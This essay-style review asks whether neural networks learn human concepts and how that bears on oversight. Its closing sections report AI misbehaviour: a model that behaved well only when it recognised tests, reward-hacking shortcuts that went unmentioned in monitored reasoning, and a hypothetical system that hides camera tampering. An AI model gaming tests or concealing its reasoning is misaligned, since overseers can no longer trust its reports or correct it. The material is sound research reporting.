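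The proof may still turn out to contain new objects, most likely among its intermediate definitions, which few people have read. According to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge's own outline doesn't make sense to experts in the field, and one of them wrote that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with several AI models, reduces the main estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

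The original proof is less strange than its length suggests. A written version would take about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore, and Alpöge suspected that most of it was unnecessary. Alpöge had earlier said it would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein confirmed that the shorter proof passes the same kinds of checks, but it still has to be explained.

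### Certainty without shared ideas

Mathematicians could be sure of the result within a day because checking a Lean proof doesn't require understanding it. A Lean proof contains every logical step, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that users also run independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Some of the newest checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof.

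The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks on Alpöge's code:

| Check | How it was settled |
|---|---|
| The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it |
| The code proves exactly that statement | Two independent programs compared them |
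| Every step is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers tested them |

Only the first check depends on human concepts. People have to agree on what the zeta function and its zeros are to know what the code proved. They don't need to understand the definitions that the proof introduces, because once the checks succeed, a mistake in those definitions can't make the final statement false. Mathematicians can therefore accept a model's theorem without understanding the ideas behind its proof. This is also why people who oversee AI systems find it attractive to check results instead of reasons.

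Such a check doesn't measure how much a person can learn from a proof. In a much smaller example, the first hundred odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199, add up to 10,000. A computer can verify this by doing all the additions. A person learns more from a picture in which each odd number forms an L-shaped border around the previous square, so that the first n odd numbers make a square of side n. Both arguments are valid, so a kernel would accept either one.

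Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about whether the first kind of argument is enough. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, put "proof" in quotation marks because they argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. The dispute is partly about that word, since the theorem is true either way. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, calls the result amazing but says understanding is the goal, and expects mathematicians to reach it together over time. By Freiesleben's criterion, any new concept in the proof would become human as soon as a mathematician could use and explain it.

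### What a proof reveals about the model

A proof that everyone understands is poor evidence about a model's internal concepts. A model that writes for mathematicians has to use their definitions, and one that writes Lean has to build on a library that people wrote, so the proof will contain familiar terms whatever the model's activations represent. Similarly, when Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which is correct arithmetic but not the method it had used.

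A model's written and formal proofs can also differ. According to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof could be valid without showing whether the written argument works. At least one of the two texts, and possibly both, must then be a poor guide to how the model found the result.

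A model might produce an unfamiliar proof without using an alien concept, by trying a great many familiar moves and keeping those that work, just as a chess program can find an odd-looking move by searching. To find out whether Claude represents anything like a chain of theta lifts, researchers would have to look for it in the activations and test whether changing it alters the mathematics as they predict. Nobody appears to have published such a study of any model that produced these proofs.

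## Which conditions predict agreement with human concepts

The networks in these cases differ in nearly every respect that might matter.

| Case | Training data | Objective | Architecture | How researchers measured agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | Games against itself | Winning | Convolutional | Probes, lessons for grandmasters | Many human concepts, some unfamiliar combinations |
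| KataGo (Go) | Games against itself | Winning | Convolutional, later transformer | Attacks, edited positions | Superhuman play, poor judgement of rings |
| Othello-GPT | Lists of moves | Next move | Transformer | Probes, interventions | The board, calculated by many small rules |
| Orbit models | Simulated positions | Next position | Transformer | Fine-tuning, probes | Ellipses or forces, depending on the set-up |
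| Clock arithmetic | Sums of arbitrary symbols | Correct answer | Mostly small transformers | Analysis of weights and activations | Known mathematics in an unfamiliar procedure |
| Route-finding | Small graphs | Shortest path | Two-layer transformer | Comparison with a hand-written program | Known mathematics in an unfamiliar procedure |
| Llama and GPT-J (addition) | Human text | Next word | Transformer | Interventions | Circles in base ten, no column addition |
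| ESM-2 (proteins) | Protein sequences | Hidden amino acids | Transformer | Database labels, altered inputs | Many biological concepts, apparently not the physics of folding |

Comparing the rows reveals little about causes. AlphaZero and ESM-2, for example, differ in data, objective and architecture, and researchers measured their agreement with experts in different ways. Experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed are much better evidence, but there are fewer of them, and most measure which solution a network learned or how similar two networks are, rather than agreement with people.

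### Human data and shared tasks

AlphaZero shows that a network can learn human concepts without imitating people. In Go, commentators' terms were about as easy to predict from a self-play network as from one trained on human moves. Human data does seem to supply conventions, such as base ten in language models' arithmetic.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks, varying data and tasks separately, and compared each pair's activations on the same inputs. The activations were more alike when the two networks had shared more training examples. In another experiment, both networks saw the same pictures, each containing a shape, a digit and a colour. Their activations were least alike when one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, and most alike when both learned to name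 all three properties. So networks trained on identical data can form different representations if their tasks differ. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture, and the study did not compare them with people.

If the same holds between networks and people, a network should share the human concepts that help with its task and may lack the others. This fits the Hex agent's trouble with dead cells and KataGo's trouble with rings and repeated positions, all of which rarely or never affected the result in training. How often a concept affects the training score may be a better predictor of whether a network learns it than how basic the concept seems to people. But this pattern was noticed afterwards in a handful of cases, and ladders don't fit it well, because they are common but were learned late.

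### Architecture and depth

The delay with ladders probably has more to do with architecture, since adding transformer blocks made networks trained on the same games better at recognising them. With planetary orbits, limiting a network to two past positions led it towards Newton's force instead of Kepler's ellipse. Both experiments changed the range over which a network could use information. A short range made ladders harder to learn and forces easier, which makes sense because a ladder can depend on a stone across the board, while the force on a planet depends only on where it is now. An architecture seems to favour a human concept when its limits suit that concept, so we shouldn't expect any architecture to favour human concepts in general.

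Sometimes architecture affects only which of two unfamiliar methods a network learns, as when a change in attention switched networks from the clock method to the pizza method. A change that helps a network learn one human concept may also not help with another. For example, the vision transformer trained to play Go still lost to attacks that used rings of stones.

Agreement also varies with depth within a network. In chess, many human concepts become easier to predict over the first ten or so layers, while the last layers mostly concern which move to play. Usama and Chang (2026) found a similar division in *Convergence Without Understanding*, which compared 14 language models on 800 questions. They split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. They then measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0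 to 1 that compares how two networks' activations vary across the same inputs. Average similarity was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. Comparing only the earlier layers would therefore overestimate how alike two models are.

### Pressure towards simple solutions

Weight decay only partly favours solutions that people can understand. In clock arithmetic, it helped to replace memorised answers with circles. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports what happened when networks were trained on addition modulo 53 long after they had learned to generalise. With weight decay on, the part of the activations needed for the calculation grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had generalised, the solution stayed compact.

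Weight decay favours using many frequencies because it penalises the squares of the weights. Suppose two frequencies are equally useful. Using one at strength 1 gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while using both at strength ½ gives the same total support for the right answer with a penalty of only ¼ + ¼ = ½. The solution with the smallest penalty therefore uses every available frequency, although a person would find a single one simpler.

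*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training can produce the right outputs from disordered internal representations. Its main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites. A small network generates each picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour, so researchers can draw what any neuron computes by recording its activation at every pixel. The neurons in the skull's network mostly form symmetric patterns used for both halves of the face. Changing a single weight can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink.

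Kumar and colleagues then took the same architecture with random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The new picture looked identical, but the hidden layers were a patchwork with no symmetry, and changing a weight distorted the skull incoherently. They call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one idea, and entangled because changing one thing also disturbs others. To check that the result didn't depend on examining neurons and weights one at a time, they also examined combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once, with similar results.

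The skull example shows that networks with identical outputs can have different internals, but the cause of the difference is much less clear. The bred network grew gradually, had no fixed target and depended on people's choices at every step. Those choices may also explain why its parts match human ideas about faces. Kumar and colleagues suspect that pursuing a single fixed objective is a large part of the problem, and they don't blame gradient descent itself.

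Their evidence from large models is more limited. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They ran each problem three times. Llama's addition supports the opposite conclusion, because the model uses largely the same few neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, varied only the number of layers in such picture networks. They scored each network by the share of weights they could change slightly while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly on either side. The pattern of connections also mattered. Removing neurons that duplicated others produced more orderly networks, while networks pruned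 by standard methods to the same number of weights scored zero. The score is imperfect because a weight that hardly affects the picture would also count towards it.

Gradient descent can reach orderly solutions if something rewards order. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) rewarded orderly activations directly. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first one's activations, and penalised the first network when the rebuilding failed. This made the hidden patterns in a butterfly picture more regular. On division modulo 97, a network trained this way generalised in about a twelfth as many steps as one trained with weight decay alone, not counting the second network's training.

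This agrees with Freeborn's (2026) argument in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that patchwork solutions are the default because training usually finds them first and there is little pressure to unify them once predictions are good enough. Order may also have practical benefits, since *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that orderly networks forget less when they learn something new. But an orderly representation needn't match human concepts, because a pattern can be easy to compress even if nobody has a name for it.

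### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader prediction in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then checked how much the two lists overlap:

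$$s_i=\frac{|N^{\text{image}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}\quad\text{with } k=10$$

Here N is the list of nearest neighbours of item i. If two of the ten neighbours match, the score for that picture is 0.2. The overall score is the average over all pictures, and unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

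"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why networks converge on similar representations. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, so networks with broad training are more likely to find the same one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some networks learn by predicting which things occur together. In this world, the similarity such a network learns between a and b is, up to a constant,

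$$\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If lemons are four times as likely as usual when tea is nearby, the similarity between them is log 4, whether the network learns from pictures or words. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

Research on colour provides some evidence that such convergence can include people. Researchers estimated distances between colours from how often they occur together in images, and separately from language models. Both sets of distances roughly matched how people perceive colours. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that the distinctions that vision and language models share match human judgments.

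Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size alone can raise similarity scores. Measures that compare the overall structure of the activations give positive scores even to unrelated networks, and the scores are higher when the networks have many activations per layer. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture and repeating the calculation. After they corrected for chance, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed on which items are close neighbours.

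Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this remaining agreement is coarse. Among about a thousand pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles. In a much larger collection, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million pictures, agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection doesn't by itself remove agreement. When they compared the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed about the same at every collection size.

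They also tested 55 language models and found that the newest ones no longer follow the trend in which models with higher scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agree more with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) recovered the trend by using detailed captions written by people. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with vision models was 0.66 with these captions and 0.46 with captions from Wikipedia. Scores on a mathematics benchmark did not correlate significantly with agreement. This study again used only 1,024 pictures at a time, so it doesn't resolve the objection about fine detail.

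The result also depends on what has to match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that better models converge in how items relate to one another, including their overall structure, but that the trend weakens as the comparison requires distances to match more closely. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions that make a model more likely to produce each word, and finds that a single rotation roughly maps a language model's directions onto a vision model's. Adding a rotated direction to one part of an image's representation changed which object a vision-language model reported there, so the match has some causal significance.

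Models may also agree for reasons unrelated to the world they represent. Usama and Chang found that untrained language models were more alike (CKA 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so architecture probably accounts for much of the similarity. Except in mathematics, trained models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). If models converged because they represented the world correctly, they should be more alike on the questions they got right. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA, among other measures, is inflated, so the differences between these scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

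The Platonic Representation Hypothesis applies less directly to expert concepts. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, and concede that specialised ones might find effective shortcuts. AlphaZero and ESM-2 are specialised, yet both learned many expert concepts, so a network doesn't need to perform many tasks to learn them. Huh and colleagues also point out that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds would work as well.

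### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2020, is explicitly about human concepts. It starts from the fact that most details of a system don't matter far away from it. For example, the position of each molecule in a gas makes no difference to someone across the room, but the temperature might. It claims that the world can be summarised by the information that does matter at a distance, that a wide range of minds learn approximately the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use.

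AlphaZero's chess concepts support the hypothesis. For planetary orbits, the hypothesis would seem to favour Kepler's description over Newton's if the only goal is to predict the planet's future. The shape of a planet's ellipse stays the same, so it remains useful for predicting positions far ahead, while the force changes as the planet moves. The network with a long context did learn Kepler's description. Newton's law is the better summary for someone who also wants to explain falling apples, which the network did not have to do.

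The hypothesis is less helpful when several summaries work equally well. Any frequency works in clock arithmetic, and a slightly wrong way of counting liberties works in ordinary games of Go. The hypothesis is also hard to refute with cases like these, because one can always respond that a missing concept wasn't natural for that training data.

### Agreement between networks

Schiffman provides some of the clearest evidence that separately trained networks reach the same solution. His method searches for directions along which the activations vary strongly and which affect a chosen output. It then tests whether the network still works when only these directions remain, and whether it fails without them. He calls a set of directions that passes both tests an algorithmic core.

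He first trained three small transformers to predict a random process with four states. In each network, a core of 3 dimensions out of 64 was enough for normal accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The cores lay in almost unrelated directions in the three networks, but their contents had a correlation of about 0.99. The rule for updating each core from one step to the next also closely matched the mathematics of the process.

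In six language models of very different sizes, a single direction determined whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. When Schiffman reversed it for a sentence that began "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

This is agreement between networks, which doesn't imply convergence on human concepts. Grammatical number is a human concept, but the models learned from text by people who follow the rule. Schiffman also chose the concept in advance, by searching for directions that affect the choice between singular and plural verbs. Networks can also agree on a mistake, as several Go programs did about rings. A concept that several networks share is probably not an accident of one training run, but researchers still have to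 test whether people share it.

### Capability and understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people directly whether they could understand the features of six vision transformers. Two had learned to predict human category labels. The other four were foundation models, trained on broad data for many uses. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

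Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture or described the feature. Clicking at random would score 50. A description's plausibility is its similarity to the pictures, as measured by another AI model, and chance is 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions were.

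| Model | Training | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
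| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Every foundation model did worse than ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size, on all three measures of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at predicting where its features would be active.

Models had more understandable features when those features were concentrated in small regions of a picture, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. Features were also more understandable in models that agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreeing about fine visual similarities made no clear difference, and neither did relying on the same parts of a picture as people do. Performance on three vision tasks did not predict how understandable a model's features were.

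Colin and colleagues criticise earlier work that ranked models by how many of their units match human labels, because people may be puzzled by a unit that overlaps with a labelled concept and may easily understand a feature that has no label. The same problem affects any study that counts matches, including those that compare protein features with a database.

With only six models, a correlation has to be very strong to stand out from chance. Most of the correlations with performance were negative, and some were fairly large, so a trade-off between a model's capability and how easily people can understand its features remains possible. The foundation models also differ from the others in both data and objective, and we can't tell which of these made their features harder to understand.

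In a 2019 post about the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, Evan Hubinger set out a conjecture about how a model's capability affects how easily people can understand it. Under this conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are harder because their abstractions are confused. Near human level, the abstractions become crisp and models become easier to understand. Beyond that, the abstractions become alien and models become harder to understand again.

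AlphaZero partly fits this curve. Most human concepts became easier to predict as it improved, and at least one later faded, but the probes can't show whether an alien concept replaced it. The foundation models' low scores would fit the final decline, but their training could explain the scores equally well. ViT-S and ViT-B are a fairer comparison because they differ mainly in size. People could locate the larger model's features more accurately, but their descriptions were no more plausible.

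Comparing how well people understand different models is also difficult. In a study of nine models, Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants which of two pictures activates a feature. Colin and colleagues repeated the test for two of these models, replacing the most informative example pictures with uninformative ones. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for the other, apparently by ruling out the wrong picture. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two models.

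Nobody appears to have properly tested Hubinger's conjecture. To do so, researchers would have to train one architecture on one dataset to many levels of capability, from weak to superhuman, and have people judge the features at each level.

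## What this means for overseeing capable systems

Some forms of oversight depend more than others on whether a network shares human concepts. People who label a network's activations with human concepts can find only the concepts they share with it, though teaching them new words for the model's concepts might help them find more. People can read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers without looking at its activations, but the words must have their usual meaning and reflect how the model reached its answer. Checking results depends least on shared concepts, since people need them only to specify what they want.

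### Reading activations with human labels

Human labels work well when people already know what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. After they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

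A language model can learn the human concept of being tested from text, and the researchers had reason to suspect its presence. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate may be higher than 8%.

A familiar label can also attach to the wrong thing. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. To do this well, it has to represent what is happening in the vault, including tricks that nobody watching the video would notice. To get this information, people train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

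A reporter that translates what the predictor represents about the diamond would do as well in this training as one that works out what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | What the video shows | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | No diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

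The reporters disagree only in the last case, and people can't use it for training because they would label it wrongly. A linear probe is a simple reporter, so it has the same weakness. A researcher who suspects that her probe for basketballs responds to the colour orange can test it on a pumpkin, but she can't construct such a test if she has no way to tell what is true. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of training methods that might favour the translator, and described how each could fail.

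Translation may get harder as models become more capable. Training on human text rewards a model for predicting when people will call something a tree, including when a convincing fake fools them. It rewards the model much less for representing what people would call a tree after years of studying biology. Researchers who find the concept "tree" in the model may therefore have found people's fallible judgement about trees. A far more capable model might also predict the world in terms that have little to do with trees. Suppose it simulated every molecule in front of a camera. A person who wanted to know whether there was a tree would still have to work it out from the positions of the molecules. The model may never have learned to do this if nothing in training rewarded it.

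The natural abstraction hypothesis is more optimistic, claiming that some concepts are useful to any learner. If a very capable model represents trees as units, as people do, translating its representation would take little extra computation. AlphaZero's chess concepts support this view and KataGo's misjudgement of rings counts against it, but both are narrow systems. People's ordinary judgement may also be good enough for many purposes. Relying on it becomes dangerous mainly when a powerful system optimises for whatever people judge to be good, since deceiving them may be the easiest way to score highly.

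### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machine concepts, just as chess players needed words such as "fork" and "pin" to discuss one another's play. A word is less detailed than a list of activations but more specific than a general remark about a model's style, and people can combine it with other words. A new name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, also reminds researchers that a neuron's concept may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

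Hewitt and colleagues don't think larger models will automatically come to share our concepts. They think the gap between models' concepts and ours narrowed while models were catching up with people, but will widen as models learn to do things people can't. Superhuman performance alone doesn't imply a wider gap, since AlphaZero far surpassed people and still learned many of their concepts.

To show how new words could work, they added several to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open language model from Google. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each word and left the rest of the model fixed, so Gemma behaved exactly as before whenever the new words were absent. One of the words was meant to make Gemma vary its answers. Without it, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7 when repeatedly asked for a whole number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly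 chosen target. Ten truly random guesses would have a 69% chance. Gemma's guesses were much more varied with the new word.

The researchers trained another word to help people learn about the model. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word to favour the answers with the highest scores. Answers that were "extremely good" in this new sense then scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. The researchers also compared the word with its opposite rather than with the ordinary word "good", so it may add nothing to what "good" already means. But it did draw attention to one of Gemma's preferences. When asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and it often gave refusals its lowest scores.

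Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts and then asked Gemma what the words meant. To check an explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

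| What the word should produce | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words, although Gemma had never been trained on descriptions of those words. But a stronger model, Gemini, wrote the descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's description of "like" merely reflects how often the word appeared in those answers.

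Some of the synonyms were very strange, such as "lack" for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened Gemini's answers, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a way that makes no sense to people. Other synonyms probably have a more ordinary explanation. Training for the "like" concept started from the numbers for the word "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the result were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which hardly affected its behaviour. These synonyms may just reflect the starting point.

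Researchers chose these concepts in advance, so the experiments mostly teach human ideas to models. One new word came closest to naming a machine-specific concept. It referred to answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time when its prompt contained five examples instead. The experiment passed a concept from one model to another, but no person had to understand what the answers had in common.

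New words can also help control a model even if nobody fully understands them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes training a word for an unwanted trait and using it as the prompt while the model learns from data that contain the trait. Developers remove the word before people use the model. The aim is for the model to associate the trait with the word instead of adopting the trait in general.

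### Models as teachers

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models explain their own concepts. Over a long conversation, a model would keep track of what the user already knows and choose explanations that go slightly beyond it. For example, a language model with AlphaZero's skill could name an unfamiliar chess idea, set puzzles to suit a particular player and answer her questions, none of which AlphaZero did for the grandmasters who studied its moves.

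The model may be an unreliable teacher. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they think direct inspection may be better for safety-critical uses. A model can also mislead people unintentionally, as when Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum it had done differently. Researchers might guard against false explanations by questioning the model while they switch parts of it on and off, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A false explanation would then have to fit the effects of these changes. But the researchers would have to interpret those effects correctly, which brings back the problem of translation.

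It would also be hard to measure whether the lessons work, because users and conversations differ. A user's feeling that she has understood is poor evidence, since people in Colin and colleagues' study were most confident about the vision model whose features they were worst at locating. Kim and colleagues recommend checking whether people get better at a real task, such as finding faults in a model.

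### Reading written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning starts out in human language because the models learned to write from human text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety, since people can check the text for an intent to misbehave, but warns that it may be fragile. Developers further train these models with reinforcement learning, which often rewards only the final answer and so doesn't directly push a model to keep its reasoning readable or complete.

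*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then return to coherent answers. Claude models were easier to read. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One commenter under *The unintelligibility is ours* thinks such wording is mere drift, because a more efficient language would probably not repeat a word several times in a row.

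Readers can sometimes follow a model's reasoning even when its wording is odd. In a sample that OpenAI published, a model's reasoning about whether to break an instruction not to use code includes the statement that its overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation". "Vantage" makes little sense there, but a reader can still tell that the passage is about the risk of being caught.

Developers can also counter the drift toward unreadable reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its performance slightly worse. A commenter on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* suspects that Anthropic also trains its models to write readable reasoning. If so, the readability of Claude's reasoning is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does by itself.

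A model's reasoning can be readable and still leave out information the model used to reach its answer. *TRACE* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models trained with reinforcement learning usually don't mention a hint in the question even when they have used it.

Some of the best evidence that training can make this worse comes from a small Google training run that was not part of any production model. Google's researchers analysed it to estimate the effect of training directly on written reasoning, looking for shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts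 that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the written reasoning caused the decrease. But the run was small, and other kinds of training may affect the reasoning differently.

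A model that could control its reasoning text might also hide things deliberately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats this lack of control as reassuring. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

Developers may even choose to make reasoning less visible. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) says *The Information* reported in September that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Overseers would then lose evidence that is sometimes hard to replace. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

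### Checking results instead of reasons

If people can verify a result, they don't need to understand how the model reached it. Formal proofs are the best case. If a computer checked a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could be sure the hypothesis was true without understanding the proof. A proof covers every case its theorem applies to, while most other checks cover only the cases somebody tried. That is why KataGo's long record of wins didn't reveal that it misjudged rings of stones.

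A model trained to pass a check may also learn to pass it without doing what the check was meant to ensure. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, agents found more complex ways to do this that were harder to detect. Until then, the only general remedy had been for people to watch for unintended behaviour, which the paper predicts will become impractical as outputs grow more complex. In the vault example, a reward based on the video would be just as high for hiding a theft as for preventing one.

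People can't safely test a plan by carrying it out if failure would be irreversible. They can test the model in simulated situations first, but Sonnet 4.5's perfect score shows that such a test may measure only whether the model recognises that it is being tested. People therefore have to judge the model's reasons for such a plan in advance, which requires some concepts that people and the model share.

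### How much of a network people need to understand

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete understanding of networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to have this aim, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces that the team now prefers partial understanding that helps with a specific safety problem. The team chooses a task that stands in for the problem, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and tries the simplest methods first.

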